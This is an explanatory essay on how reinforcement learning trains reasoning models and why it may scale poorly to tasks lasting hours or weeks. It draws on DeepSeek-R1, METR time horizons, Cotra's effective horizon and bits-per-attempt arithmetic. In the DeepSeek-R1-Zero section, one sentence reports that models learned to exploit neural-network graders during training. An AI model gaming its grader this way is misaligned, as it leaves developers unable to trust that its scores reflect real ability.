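# Training data for long reasoning: why reinforcement learning may be harder to extend to tasks of hours, days and weeks

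## How reasoning models learn from graded attempts

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working before it answers. OpenAI released the first ones, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its own, R1, in January 2025, and *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025) describes how the company trained it. Progress sped up around this time. The research group Epoch AI finds that the top score on its index of model capabilities has risen by 14 points a year since o1-preview, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason in this way.

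Reasoning models differ from earlier language models mainly in how they are trained. Earlier models learned mostly by imitating text, while reasoning models also learn by trial and error. The model attempts a task several times, a grader scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the model so that the better attempts become more likely. This is reinforcement learning, which Nathan Lambert, a researcher who teaches a course on training language models, calls "the load-bearing step" in training the most capable models. It has worked very well on short problems whose answers a program can check. Whether it can work as well on tasks that take a skilled person hours, days or weeks depends on what each round of training needs.

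### Tokens, pretraining and reasoning traces

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software then picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Because the pick is random, the same question can lead to a different answer each time. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, the numbers that training changes. DeepSeek-V3, the model R1 was built on, has 671 billion parameters.

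Most of a model's knowledge comes from pretraining. The developer trains the model on an enormous amount of text to predict each token from the ones before it, adjusting the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. DeepSeek-V3 was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Pretraining is a form of imitation, which becomes less reliable as tasks get longer because errors compound. Understanding AI's *Reinforcement learning, explained with a minimum of math and jargon* (2025) describes a neural network that the computer scientist Stephane Ross trained to copy his driving in a racing video game. Ross rarely left the middle of the track, so his recordings contained few examples of how to get back there. When the network drifted a little, it made a worse error because the recordings hardly covered its new situation, and it soon drove off the edge. A model that writes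 thousands of tokens in a row can compound its errors in the same way.

A reasoning trace (or "chain of thought") is the text a model writes before its answer, including any false starts and corrections. In *Lecture 5* of his course, Lambert gives the example of adding up all the prime numbers below 20. A reasoning model first writes that 2 is prime, that 3 is prime, that 4 is not, and so on. It then adds the primes one by one and states the answer, 77. Every token it writes becomes part of the input for the next token, so the trace works like scratch paper. For harder problems, a trace can run to thousands of tokens.

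### One round of training

Suppose a developer wants to use the question about primes for training. The developer stores it with the correct answer, and a round then goes like this:

1. The software draws the question from a collection of tasks and gives it to the model.
2. The model makes several separate attempts, each of them complete from question to final answer. The attempts differ because of the random draws.
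3. A grader gives each attempt a reward. Here the grader can be a few lines of code that compare the final answer with 77 and return 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.
4. The software changes the parameters so that attempts with above-average rewards become more likely and the others less likely.

Then it draws another task and starts again, thousands of times over. When a program can check the results, as it can here, researchers call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Nobody shows the model how to solve the problem, and the grader checks only the answer, not the trace. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used an earlier version of this loop. It had a model write out reasoning for many questions, trained the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers, and repeated the process.

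The last step on the list needs some mathematics. The aim is to raise the expected reward, meaning the average reward over all the attempts the model might make. A grader gives no hint about how to do this. It returns a 1 or a 0, and there is no slope to follow from that number back to billions of parameters. Policy-gradient methods get around the problem by using something the model does compute, namely the probability of its own attempt. ("Policy" is the field's word for the model in training.) Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, his textbook on the subject, writes the update in roughly this form:

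Δθ ∝ A × ∇ log π(attempt | task)

Here θ stands for the parameters and π for the probability that the model gives to that exact sequence of tokens. The term ∇ log π is the direction in which changing the parameters would raise the attempt's probability fastest. The advantage, A, is a single number that measures how good the attempt was. The software moves the parameters in that direction if A is positive and in the opposite direction if A is negative, and it moves them further when A is further from zero.

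This works because the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm (∇π = π ∇ log π). The gradient of the expected reward is therefore an average, over the model's attempts, of reward times ∇ log π, and you can estimate that average by sampling. A few attempts give a rough estimate of how to adjust the model's parameters, and many attempts give a good one, without anybody having to know how the grader works.

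The simplest choice for A would be the raw reward. The resulting estimates are correct on average but very noisy, and Lambert notes that the noise is worse when most rewards are zeros and ones. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline, such as the average reward. A suitable baseline reduces the noise without changing the average direction of the update. It also makes failed attempts less likely, because subtracting the baseline turns a reward of 0 into a negative advantage, whereas a raw reward of 0 has no effect on the parameters.

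### The group-relative advantage

Algorithms differ in where the baseline comes from. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), for years a standard choice, trains a second network to predict the reward, usually one about as large as the model itself. Shao and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, did away with the second network and compared each attempt with the other attempts at the same task. They called the method group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. Its advantage is

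A = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Say the model makes eight attempts and two succeed. The rewards are two ones and six zeros, so the mean is 0.25. The squared distance from the mean is 0.5625 for a success and 0.0625 for a failure. These average 0.1875 over the eight attempts, and the standard deviation is the square root of that, 0.433. Each success gets an advantage of 0.75 ÷ 0.433, or about +1.73, and each failure gets −0.25 ÷ 0.433, or about −0.58. (Some software computes the standard deviation by dividing by seven instead of eight, which gives +1.62 and −0.54. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on a related algorithm, points out that the estimate depends on this convention.) Successes are rarer than failures here, so each one counts three times as much, and the group's advantages add up to zero.

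The same arithmetic for other results looks like this:

| Successes out of eight | Mean reward | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | – |

The top row, where all eight attempts fail, is the main concern for long tasks. Every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task, however much computing the attempts took. (The standard deviation is also zero, so the software adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero.) The model also learns nothing when every attempt succeeds.

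Developers try to avoid both cases. According to Lambert, many of them sample attempts in advance and keep only tasks on which the model's pass rate, the share of its attempts that succeed, is around 20% to 80%. Some also replace groups with identical rewards during training with attempts at other tasks.

The division by the standard deviation is more contentious. It gives more weight to lopsided groups, as the +2.65 for a lone success shows, and some researchers see this as an unwanted bias. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves the division out, so the example above would give +0.75 and −0.25. But Lambert points out that this variant gives less weight to tasks the model has only just begun to solve, which may be the ones it can learn the most from.

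GRPO also limits how far a single batch of attempts can shift the model's probabilities, and it penalizes the model for drifting away from a reference copy. It gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. If an attempt of 5,000 tokens ends in the right answer, all 5,000 become more likely, including the ones that didn't contribute to the answer.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The clearest public example of this loop at scale is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the more experimental of the two models that DeepSeek presented in January 2025. Developers normally train a pretrained model on examples of good answers before they start reinforcement learning. DeepSeek skipped that stage. The team suspected that human reasoning patterns would limit what the model explored, and Guo and colleagues note that human solutions often leave out the reflecting and checking. The instructions to the model asked for a reasoning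 process between one pair of tags and an answer between another, and said nothing about how to reason. (R1 itself had several further stages of training, partly because R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese.)

In 2025 *Nature* published a later version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. Its supplement describes the tasks that DeepSeek gathered for this kind of training: 26,000 mathematics questions from exams and competitions, 17,000 competition programming problems along with a set of real software bugs to fix, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems. A program could grade all of them. It scored mathematics answers 1 or 0 by comparing the final answer with a reference, and it ran tests on code. The team left out mathematical proofs because it is hard to tell whether a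 proof is correct.

R1-Zero's reward had two equally weighted parts, one for accuracy and one for putting the reasoning and the answer in the right tags. DeepSeek chose not to use a neural network to grade final answers or single steps in reasoning tasks, because it had seen models learn to exploit such graders in large training runs.

Each training step used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, or 512 attempts. The run lasted 10,400 steps, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts. According to the *Nature* supplement, it took roughly 198 hours, or a little over eight days, on 512 GPUs. DeepSeek's machines therefore produced and graded about seven complete attempts per second on average.

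During training, R1-Zero's single-attempt accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor. (The 77.9% is from the current version of *DeepSeek-R1*; the first version gave 71.0%.) Taking the most common answer out of 16 attempts raised the score to 86.7%. On MATH, a set of competition problems sorted into five levels of difficulty, accuracy on the three easiest levels reached 90% or more early on and then stayed flat. Most of the later progress came on the hardest level, where accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%.

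The average length of the traces also rose steadily through the run, although the model wasn't rewarded for length. DeepSeek cut attempts off at 32,768 tokens for the first 8,200 steps, then doubled the limit to 65,536. Trace length and performance both jumped at that point, which suggests that the old limit had been holding the model back.

Responses probably grew longer mostly because longer reasoning solved more problems and so earned more reward. But some of the growth could be a side effect of the algorithm. *OR Else* notes that the Dr. GRPO paper found that GRPO's formula can favour longer responses.

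### Strategies that nobody wrote down

A strategy here is a recurring pattern in how a model works through a problem in its trace. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) defines four. Verification is checking a result. Backtracking is dropping an approach that isn't working for a different one. Subgoal setting is breaking a problem into smaller steps, and backward chaining is working back from the desired result.

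Their test problem was Countdown, a number game in which all of these arise naturally. The player combines given numbers with ordinary arithmetic to reach a target, for instance to make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4. The model might try a combination, compare the result with 32 (verification), and abandon that line when the result is far too high (backtracking). It might then work backward from 32 = 8 × 4, which leaves only 8 to make from the other three numbers (backward chaining). The solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

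Such moves are fairly easy to spot in text. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) observes that a change of course in R1's traces often begins with "wait" or "alternatively". Counting these moves still requires careful definitions. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026), which uses a language model to label the steps in traces, classifies finding an error as verification and only switching to something else as backtracking.

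DeepSeek's reward didn't directly score any of these strategies. They spread because of how the update works. Early in training, a small share of attempts include a check, because people check their work in some of the pretraining text. If the check sometimes catches a mistake, attempts with a check will end in the right answer slightly more often, and so will score above their group's average slightly more often. The advantage applies to every token in the attempt, including the ones that began the check, so checking becomes slightly more likely in the next round. A phrase that doesn't affect the result appears in both good and bad attempts, so the increases and decreases in its probability roughly cancel. Over thousands of rounds, this is a form of selection, like breeding plants for yield without knowing which genes are responsible.

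OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs*, which introduced o1, describes a similar outcome. Through reinforcement learning, the model learned to correct its mistakes, break difficult steps into simpler ones, and switch approaches when one was failing. DeepSeek counted ten words that signal reflection, including "mistake", "verify" and "check", in R1-Zero's output and found that their count rose five- to sevenfold during training. The word "wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and rose sharply after step 8,000.

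These numbers should be discounted a little because they are raw counts, and longer traces contain more of every word. The surge in "wait" also came around the time DeepSeek doubled the length limit.

The most famous trace comes from an intermediate version of R1-Zero. Partway through solving an equation, the model writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and goes back over its steps. DeepSeek's paper emphasized this "aha moment", but Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that the team toned down its anthropomorphic descriptions in response to comments from the journal's reviewers. One of those reviewers, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati, considers it premature to draw conclusions about what goes on inside the model, according to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*. The selection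 explanation requires only that attempts containing a certain kind of text succeed more often than attempts without it, whatever goes on inside the model.

Selection can only work on behavior that already appears in a model's attempts, as an experiment by Gandhi and colleagues suggests. They trained two small open models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown in the same way, for 250 steps with four attempts per problem. Both started with similarly low scores, but Qwen finished at about 60% and Llama at about 30%. The difference seems to come from how the models reasoned before training, when Qwen's traces already contained a fair amount of checking and backtracking and Llama's contained very little.

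To test this explanation, the team first trained Llama on sample traces that displayed the missing behaviours, then repeated the reinforcement learning. Llama caught up with Qwen. Sample traces that ended in wrong answers worked just as well, while filler text of the same length had no effect. In models that had seen examples of all four strategies, backtracking and verification became more common during training, and the other two became less common. Gandhi and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning can only amplify behaviours that already appear in successful attempts. The evidence comes mainly from one game and two small models, but the update formula also gives reason to expect this result, since the software can only adjust the probabilities of attempts the model has made.

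Neither the reward nor the instructions specified how to check a calculation, but the pretraining text included many people's descriptions of how they do it. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that DeepSeek-V3's pretraining data contained a lot of mathematics and code, as well as some web pages with answers generated by OpenAI's models. Lambert lists it as an open question whether reinforcement learning discovers new abilities or brings out ones the model already had from pretraining.

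One odd finding supports the second view, at least for some models. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of learning from rewards, cites research in which random or even incorrect rewards had similar effects to correct ones for models such as Qwen2.5-Math. Because random rewards carry no information about which attempts were good, a rising score alone does not show that a model learned from its grades.

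### Tasks, attempts and grades

Guo and colleagues attribute their success to hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computing power. Each round of the loop uses up tasks, attempts and grades, and R1-Zero had a good supply of all three. Exams, contests and puzzle collections provided tens of thousands of tasks. Attempts could be no longer than 65,536 tokens, and the pretrained model succeeded in some of them from the start. Grading usually required only comparing two answers or running some tests.

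DeepSeek did relatively little reinforcement learning on software engineering tasks because they took so long to evaluate, and it blamed this for R1's modest progress there. R1 fixed 49.2% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs from open-source projects, compared with 42.0% for DeepSeek-V3.

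## What makes a task long, and the argument that long tasks are harder to train on

Slow evaluation, which held DeepSeek back on software engineering, is only one of the things that can make a task long. In discussions of training, the word has at least five meanings:

- Human working time is how long a skilled person would need to do the task.
- Tokens generated is how much text the model writes in one attempt.
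- Dependent steps are steps that build on earlier ones, so that an early mistake can spoil everything after it.
- Machine running time is how long the model and the software it uses stay busy.
- Delay is the wait between finishing the work and learning whether it succeeded.

These usually rise together, but some tasks are long in one sense and short in another. Copying out a novel of 100,000 words would take a typist about 42 hours at 40 words a minute, and a model would have to write more than 100,000 tokens. Yet the job is easy, because a mistake on page 10 doesn't affect page 11. A program can check the copy word by word, and different typists could copy different chapters. METR, a nonprofit that tests the abilities of AI models, doesn't count such work as long. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task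 done a thousand times. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier fixes.

A crop trial is long in a different way, because the crop takes months to grow. To compare two kinds of wheat, an agronomist chooses the plots, sows them and weighs the harvest. A model directing the trial might make a dozen decisions and write a few thousand tokens, but faster chips wouldn't bring the harvest forward. An unusual summer could also favour the worse variety, so the agronomist may need several seasons to be sure.

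In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's "Why would you ruin your career?" (September 2026), which comes to 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of running time. A computer can check the proof, so there was little delay or doubt about the result. If a developer used a problem like this for training, each attempt would take an enormous amount of compute, but grading it would take little. The crop trial would take little compute to attempt but a season to grade.

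A task can be long in several ways, and each affects training differently. More dependent steps make success less likely, while more tokens and machine running time make each attempt more expensive. Delayed feedback postpones updates to the model. Human working time matters mostly because people have to build the tasks and sometimes check the results.

### The time horizon

Most claims about how long a task AI models can handle refer to human working time. The standard measure is the time horizon, which METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time.

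The first step is to time people doing tasks. METR put together 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that take people from about a second to around 30 hours. One three-second task is to pick out the shell script from four files, and one eight-hour task is to make a program that tests trading strategies run much faster. METR paid skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and took the geometric mean of the successful times, which limits the effect of one very slow person. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours. For some tasks, METR relied on estimates.

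The second step is to have a model attempt the same tasks and fit a curve to its successes and failures. The curve has this form:

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's 50% horizon, the task length at which the formula gives a success rate of one half, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons, which implies a β of about 0.86. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours would have an 80% horizon of about 24 minutes.

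The same curve gives a rough idea of which tasks are useful for training. The usual range of pass rates for training is 20% to 80%. For the model with the two-hour horizon, the curve predicts a 20% pass rate on ten-hour tasks and 80% on 24-minute tasks. It predicts about 2% on tasks a hundred times longer than the model's horizon, but a fitted curve is unreliable that far out.

Results on individual tasks also don't follow the curve closely. METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks close to its horizon, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Under GRPO, a model would learn only from the tasks with mixed results.

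The time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, though it is commonly misread as a measure of how long an AI system can work on its own or how much a person has to know. When agents succeed, they are typically several times faster than people. In AXRP's podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, the host points out that multiplying two-digit numbers by hand and solving a simple differential equation might take equally long for people who know how, even though far fewer people can solve the equation. Rein, one of the paper's authors, replies that METR wants to factor expertise out, and that the number of actions a task requires is closer to what it wants to measure. On this view, human working time partly stands in for the number of dependent steps.

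The measured horizon also depends on which tasks are chosen and which people are timed. METR's (2026) note on the measure's limitations reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer visually than for software and research tasks. The people METR times start each task without background knowledge. In one comparison, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a project's regular maintainers to fix the same issues.

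The biggest limitation for questions about training is that a program could score every task in the original collection. The horizon is therefore a useful guide to human working time but gives almost no information about how long results take to arrive. METR points out that anything a program can grade can also serve as a training environment. The measure covers the kind of work where reinforcement learning should do best, so a rising horizon can't show that the same methods would work on something like a crop trial. METR's latest update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), partly addresses this. It adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

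### The argument in four premises

In his June 2025 essay *What comes next with reinforcement learning*, published in his newsletter Interconnects, Lambert estimated that models were generating 10,000 to 100,000 tokens per answer when they trained on mathematics and code. R1-Zero's limit of 65,536 tokens falls within that range. He estimated that the harder problems people hoped to train on next would take 1 million to 100 million tokens per answer, which is 100 times more at the low end and 1,000 times more at the high end.

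The argument that this gap will be hard to cross has four premises:

1. A model becomes skilled at a kind of task when training reinforces successful attempts at that task, or at something close to it.
2. This takes many graded attempts, and some of them have to succeed.
3. As tasks get longer, successes become rarer, grades become less informative and more expensive, suitable tasks become scarcer, and attempts become slower.
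4. There is no cheap substitute for the missing attempts, successes and grades.

If all four hold, training data becomes the bottleneck. "Data" here means graded attempts at suitable tasks, which a developer has to produce, rather than existing text. The conclusion is about the cost and speed of progress. Models could still learn to do month-long projects well, but each step in that direction would cost more than the last unless something else changes.

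### Cotra's effective horizon

A version of this argument predates reasoning models. In 2020, the researcher Ajeya Cotra drafted a report on when AI might transform the world, in which she tried to estimate how much computing it would take to train an AI that could do so. One of the report's central quantities was the "effective horizon length". According to the definition quoted in AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon*, this is how much data a model must process, on average, before we can tell with a given level of confidence whether a small change to the model makes it better or worse.

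Cotra measured this in subjective seconds. A subjective second is the time a model needs to process as much data as a person does in one second, which for reading is three or four words. The amount of computing for training is then roughly

C = F × H × D

where F is the computing the model uses per subjective second, H is the effective horizon and D is the number of data points. D depends on the size of the model. Cotra expected the relationship with H to be linear, so that doubling the horizon would double the computing. She gave the example of a video game with a blank frame inserted after every real one. The player would learn nothing from the extra frames but would have to process them anyway.

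Nobody knew what value of H to use, so Cotra spread her bets. Epoch AI, in a summary of the report, gives these figures for the estimates based on neural networks:

| Effective horizon | Subjective seconds | In everyday units | Central estimate of computing (operations) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 to 1,000 | up to 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Medium | 1,000 to 1 million | 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
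| Long | 1 million to 1 billion | 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |

The remaining 35% went to other approaches and to the possibility that all the estimates were too low. The computing in the long row is 100,000 times that in the short row. Cotra called the effective horizon the largest source of uncertainty in her forecast.

A task's effective horizon, as Cotra defines it, depends on the task's length and also on how rarely the true result arrives, how noisy it is, and how well any earlier signal predicts it. Copying a novel takes a long time but has a short effective horizon, because a program can check every word. The crop trial's effective horizon could be longer than a growing season, because one harvest might not show which variety is better. A developer who finds reliable feedback along the way can therefore shorten the effective horizon without shortening the task.

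AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses Cotra's idea to explain why AI models are better at short tasks than long ones. Developers train mainly on short tasks because these are easy to grade and take little time or compute. A model can practise predicting the next token a billion times, but there aren't a billion video games for it to practise on, and playing a billion ten-hour games would take ten billion hours.

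### One bit per month

Steve Newman, who writes the newsletter Second Thoughts, made the point more briefly in his August 2025 essay *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*. He writes that a model learns roughly one bit, a single yes or no, from each task it attempts. That is workable when attempts take seconds or minutes, but for month-long projects, he writes, "One bit of learning per month is a slow way to make progress." Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, quotes the line in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), where he calculates how much less information each token yields as attempts get longer.

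A developer could run ten thousand month-long attempts in parallel and collect ten thousand bits a month. But parallel attempts don't speed up the sequence of training rounds, because each new batch comes from a model that has learned from the last one. R1-Zero's training took 10,400 steps, which would have lasted 867 years at a month per step.

Agents might finish a month of human work in days, and faster machines would shorten that further, but neither would shorten a month spent waiting for a result.

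Newman doubts that breaking a long project into short tasks and training on those would avoid the difficulty. When he finishes one part of a large software project, he has the code, but he also understands the problem a little better and may have found a handy way to test this kind of program. Small insights like these can add up until he rethinks the whole approach. None of them carry over if a separate agent does each part and then loses its memory.

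### Lambert's cases for and against

Lambert's essay covers both sides. In the optimistic case, developers will solve two technical problems, as they have solved many others. The first is credit assignment, which means working out which of several million tokens contributed to a result that arrives at the end. The second is learning from attempts by older versions of the model. When some attempts take minutes and others take days, the model will have changed by the time the slow ones finish, but the basic algorithms are designed to learn from attempts by the current model or one very close to it.

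Past results in mathematics and code give the optimists some support. Grading only the final result worked better at scale than scoring each intermediate step, which many researchers had expected to be necessary. Lambert questions whether grading only the final result will work at all when rewards become much sparser.

Lambert begins his counterargument by questioning whether OpenAI's Deep Research, a product that searches the web and writes reports, shows that training on very long attempts works. Deep Research generates millions of tokens per query, and OpenAI says it trained the system with reinforcement learning. From OpenAI's description, Lambert thinks the training made the model more reliable at the individual tasks in the job, such as browsing and using tools, and that its ability to work for a long time comes from prompting it and letting it run.

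Lambert also points out that reinforcement learning has always needed many tries at similar problems, often in fast simulators, and that the hardest tasks allow the fewest tries. Developers can first train the model to imitate carefully prepared examples of good long attempts. He expects this to help but isn't sure it would work as a starting point for much more reinforcement learning. He was slightly pessimistic overall, because the problem was starting to look like complex robotics, where training a whole system by reinforcement learning alone is not the best method.

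If Lambert is right about Deep Research, though, the example suggests that OpenAI hadn't trained on whole reports from end to end. It also suggests that OpenAI could build a useful product for long tasks without doing so, which weakens the first premise.

### What would refute each premise

The first premise would fail if training on short tasks made models good at long ones. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, by a researcher at Epoch AI, examines this possibility. The hypothesis is that the length of a task's feedback loop predicts how much computing is needed to learn the task. Balancing a pole on your hand gives feedback in under a second, while feedback on running a company takes months or years, a difference of up to eight orders of magnitude. But a developer could do most of the training on short tasks and only a little on long ones. People seem to do something similar, since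 much of what a manager learns about running a company comes from feedback within hours or days. The researcher tentatively concluded that the hypothesis wasn't usable for forecasting, but found some theoretical support for it when models train directly on the long task. In reinforcement learning, estimates of how to adjust the model get noisier as the horizon grows, and compensating takes proportionally more samples.

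How much training on short tasks can achieve depends on whether longer tasks require new skills. AI Futures Project suspects that they eventually stop requiring them. Someone who can plan, keep notes and learn skills as needed can treat a huge project as a series of smaller ones, so going from a year to a hundred thousand years should take fewer new skills than going from a second to a day, although both are increases of roughly 100,000 times. Newman disagrees. Given two months for a project instead of one, he might spend the first couple of weeks building prototypes or taking a course, which wouldn't make sense on a shorter project. A direct test would be to train a model only on short tasks and see whether its results on long tasks improve as much as its results on short ones.

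Developers' behaviour suggests that they don't expect short tasks, or at least generic short tasks, to be enough on their own. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes a supply chain of companies that build training environments for particular skills, such as navigating a web browser or making financial models in Excel. Patel also argues that this advance preparation would be pointless if models could soon learn on the job, as people do, which would undermine the second premise. A new employee doesn't need thousands of graded attempts at a month-long project, and Newman notes that a teenager learns to drive in under 100 hours while Waymo's cars have logged millions. The need for so many attempts is therefore specific to current training methods. If a model got much better at long projects after a handful of them, that would show that the need no longer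 holds.

The third premise combines several claims, any of which could be false on its own. Navier–Stokes shows that grading can take little effort and still be decisive even when the work is enormous. There is better evidence for the claim that successes are rarer on longer tasks. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimates that by October its agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. But success rates varied more by kind of work, from 25% to 79%, and the rate for the four-to-eight-hour tasks had risen from 13% in March. A task that is too hard to learn from in one season may be a good training task by the next, so the premise depends on how rare successes are at the edge of what the current model can do. Refuting this part of it would require showing that developers can keep finding tasks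 at that edge, and grade them as well as before, as those tasks lengthen from hours to weeks.

The fourth premise is the most vulnerable, because a single good substitute would be enough to defeat it. Candidates include partial credit for progress, warm starts, curricula that lengthen tasks gradually, simulators that replace slow real-world results, and AI graders for work that no program can check. An imperfect substitute would be enough if it kept the resources needed for improvement from growing as tasks get longer, but it would have to preserve whatever makes the long task hard. If Newman is right about the insights that build up over a project, a collection of separate short exercises would fail that requirement even if a model passed every one.

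## How much one graded attempt teaches

Part of the third premise is that grades become less informative as tasks get longer. Information theory can measure how informative a grade is, in bits. If you thought an event had probability p, learning that it happened gives you −log₂ p bits. Learning that a fair coin landed heads gives you 1 bit, learning that a fair die landed on six gives you about 2.6, and learning something you were already certain of gives you none.

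Toby Ord used this measure to compare reinforcement learning with pretraining in his October 2025 essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. He calculated that the switch to reinforcement learning cuts the information a model can learn per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000. The arithmetic holds up well, but its implications for learning long tasks are much less clear.

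### Bits per token

In pretraining, the model gets feedback on every token. GPT-3 chose among about 50,000 tokens and GPT-4 among about 100,000, so a model that knew nothing would need about 16 bits to identify the next one. Knowing how common each token is reduces this to about 11 bits, and the context makes most tokens even easier to guess. Ord estimates that a token supplies about 3 bits for most of pretraining. John Schulman and his colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines put it at around 1 bit in *LoRA Without Regret* (2025).

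In reinforcement learning with a pass/fail grade, the model gets at most 1 bit of information from the whole attempt, however many tokens it wrote. DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens on a typical AIME problem when it came out, and about 23,000 after an update in May 2025. Ord therefore uses 10,000 tokens as a round number for early reasoning models. For longer tasks, he uses METR's tests of OpenAI's o3, which had a 50% time horizon of about an hour and a half. METR let o3 use about 16 million tokens per task, including both those it read and those it wrote, and Ord guesses that it wrote about 1 million of them.

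The table divides 1 bit by the length of the attempt and compares the result with Ord's 3 bits per token for pretraining. The last row uses the upper end of Lambert's estimate for the harder problems that developers hoped to train on next.

| Attempt | Tokens written | Most bits per token | Pretraining supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problem, early reasoning model | 10,000 | 0.0001 | 30,000 times as much |
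| Software task of an hour or two | 1 million | 0.000001 | 3 million times as much |
| Upper end of Lambert's estimate | 100 million | 0.00000001 | 300 million times as much |

The first two ratios would be 160,000 and 16 million with the 16 bits of early pretraining, or 10,000 and 1 million with Thinking Machines' 1 bit. The token counts are also rough, but no plausible correction would close gaps this large.

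Totals for a whole training run are just as lopsided. R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts, so its accuracy grades carried at most 5.3 million bits, or about 670 kilobytes, which is less than a typical phone photo. (It also got a grade for format, so the ceiling for both grades together is slightly higher.) DeepSeek-V3's 14.8 trillion tokens of pretraining, at 3 bits each, come to about 5.5 terabytes.

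### Why the ceiling is so low

An update can change billions of parameters and still carry only one bit of information from the grade. The update is the advantage multiplied by ∇ log π, and only the advantage depends on the grade. The software computes ∇ log π from the model and the attempt alone, so it would be the same if the right answer were different. The grade therefore affects only whether the parameters move forward or backward along a direction that the attempt has already fixed, and how far. Thinking Machines gives a formal bound, which is that the update can't carry more information about the reward than the advantage does.

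A group of attempts at the same question also carries less information than the number of attempts suggests. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a question with one right answer. Any two attempts that end in the same answer get the same grade, so the second grade adds nothing. If all eight answers differ, the grades show either which one is right or that none is, so there are nine possible outcomes. The blog post *sft v rl* (2025) proves that the grades in this case carry at most log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits, rather than 8.

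These limits apply to policy-gradient methods with a single grade at the end, not to every way of learning from experience. Thinking Machines notes that a model could learn much more from each attempt if it also learned to predict what it observes. Dwarkesh Patel similarly argues that an entrepreneur whose company fails has learned a great deal along the way, with very little of it coming from the one bit of information that the company failed.

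### Rare successes carry less information

Patel also considers how much information each attempt provides. The information a model gets per unit of computing is the number of attempts per unit of computing times the number of bits per attempt. Longer attempts mean fewer attempts per unit of computing, and each attempt provides at most 1 bit, or less when the model nearly always fails.

If the pass rate is p, a success gives −log₂ p bits and a failure gives −log₂(1 − p) bits. Weighting each by how often it happens gives the average:

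H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

At a 1% pass rate, a success is surprising and provides 6.6 bits of information, but only one attempt in a hundred succeeds. Each failure provides 0.014 bits, because failure is expected. The average is about 0.08 bits per attempt.

| Pass rate | Most bits per attempt | Attempts needed for one bit |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 20% | 0.72 | 1.4 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 2.1 |
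| 1% | 0.081 | 12 |
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 88 |

Low pass rates and long attempts both reduce the information a grade can provide per token, and the two effects multiply. METR's fitted curve predicts a pass rate of about 2% on tasks a hundred times longer than a model's 50% horizon. At that rate, a graded attempt provides at most 0.14 bits. If these attempts also take a hundred times as many tokens, the maximum per token is about 700 times lower than at the horizon.

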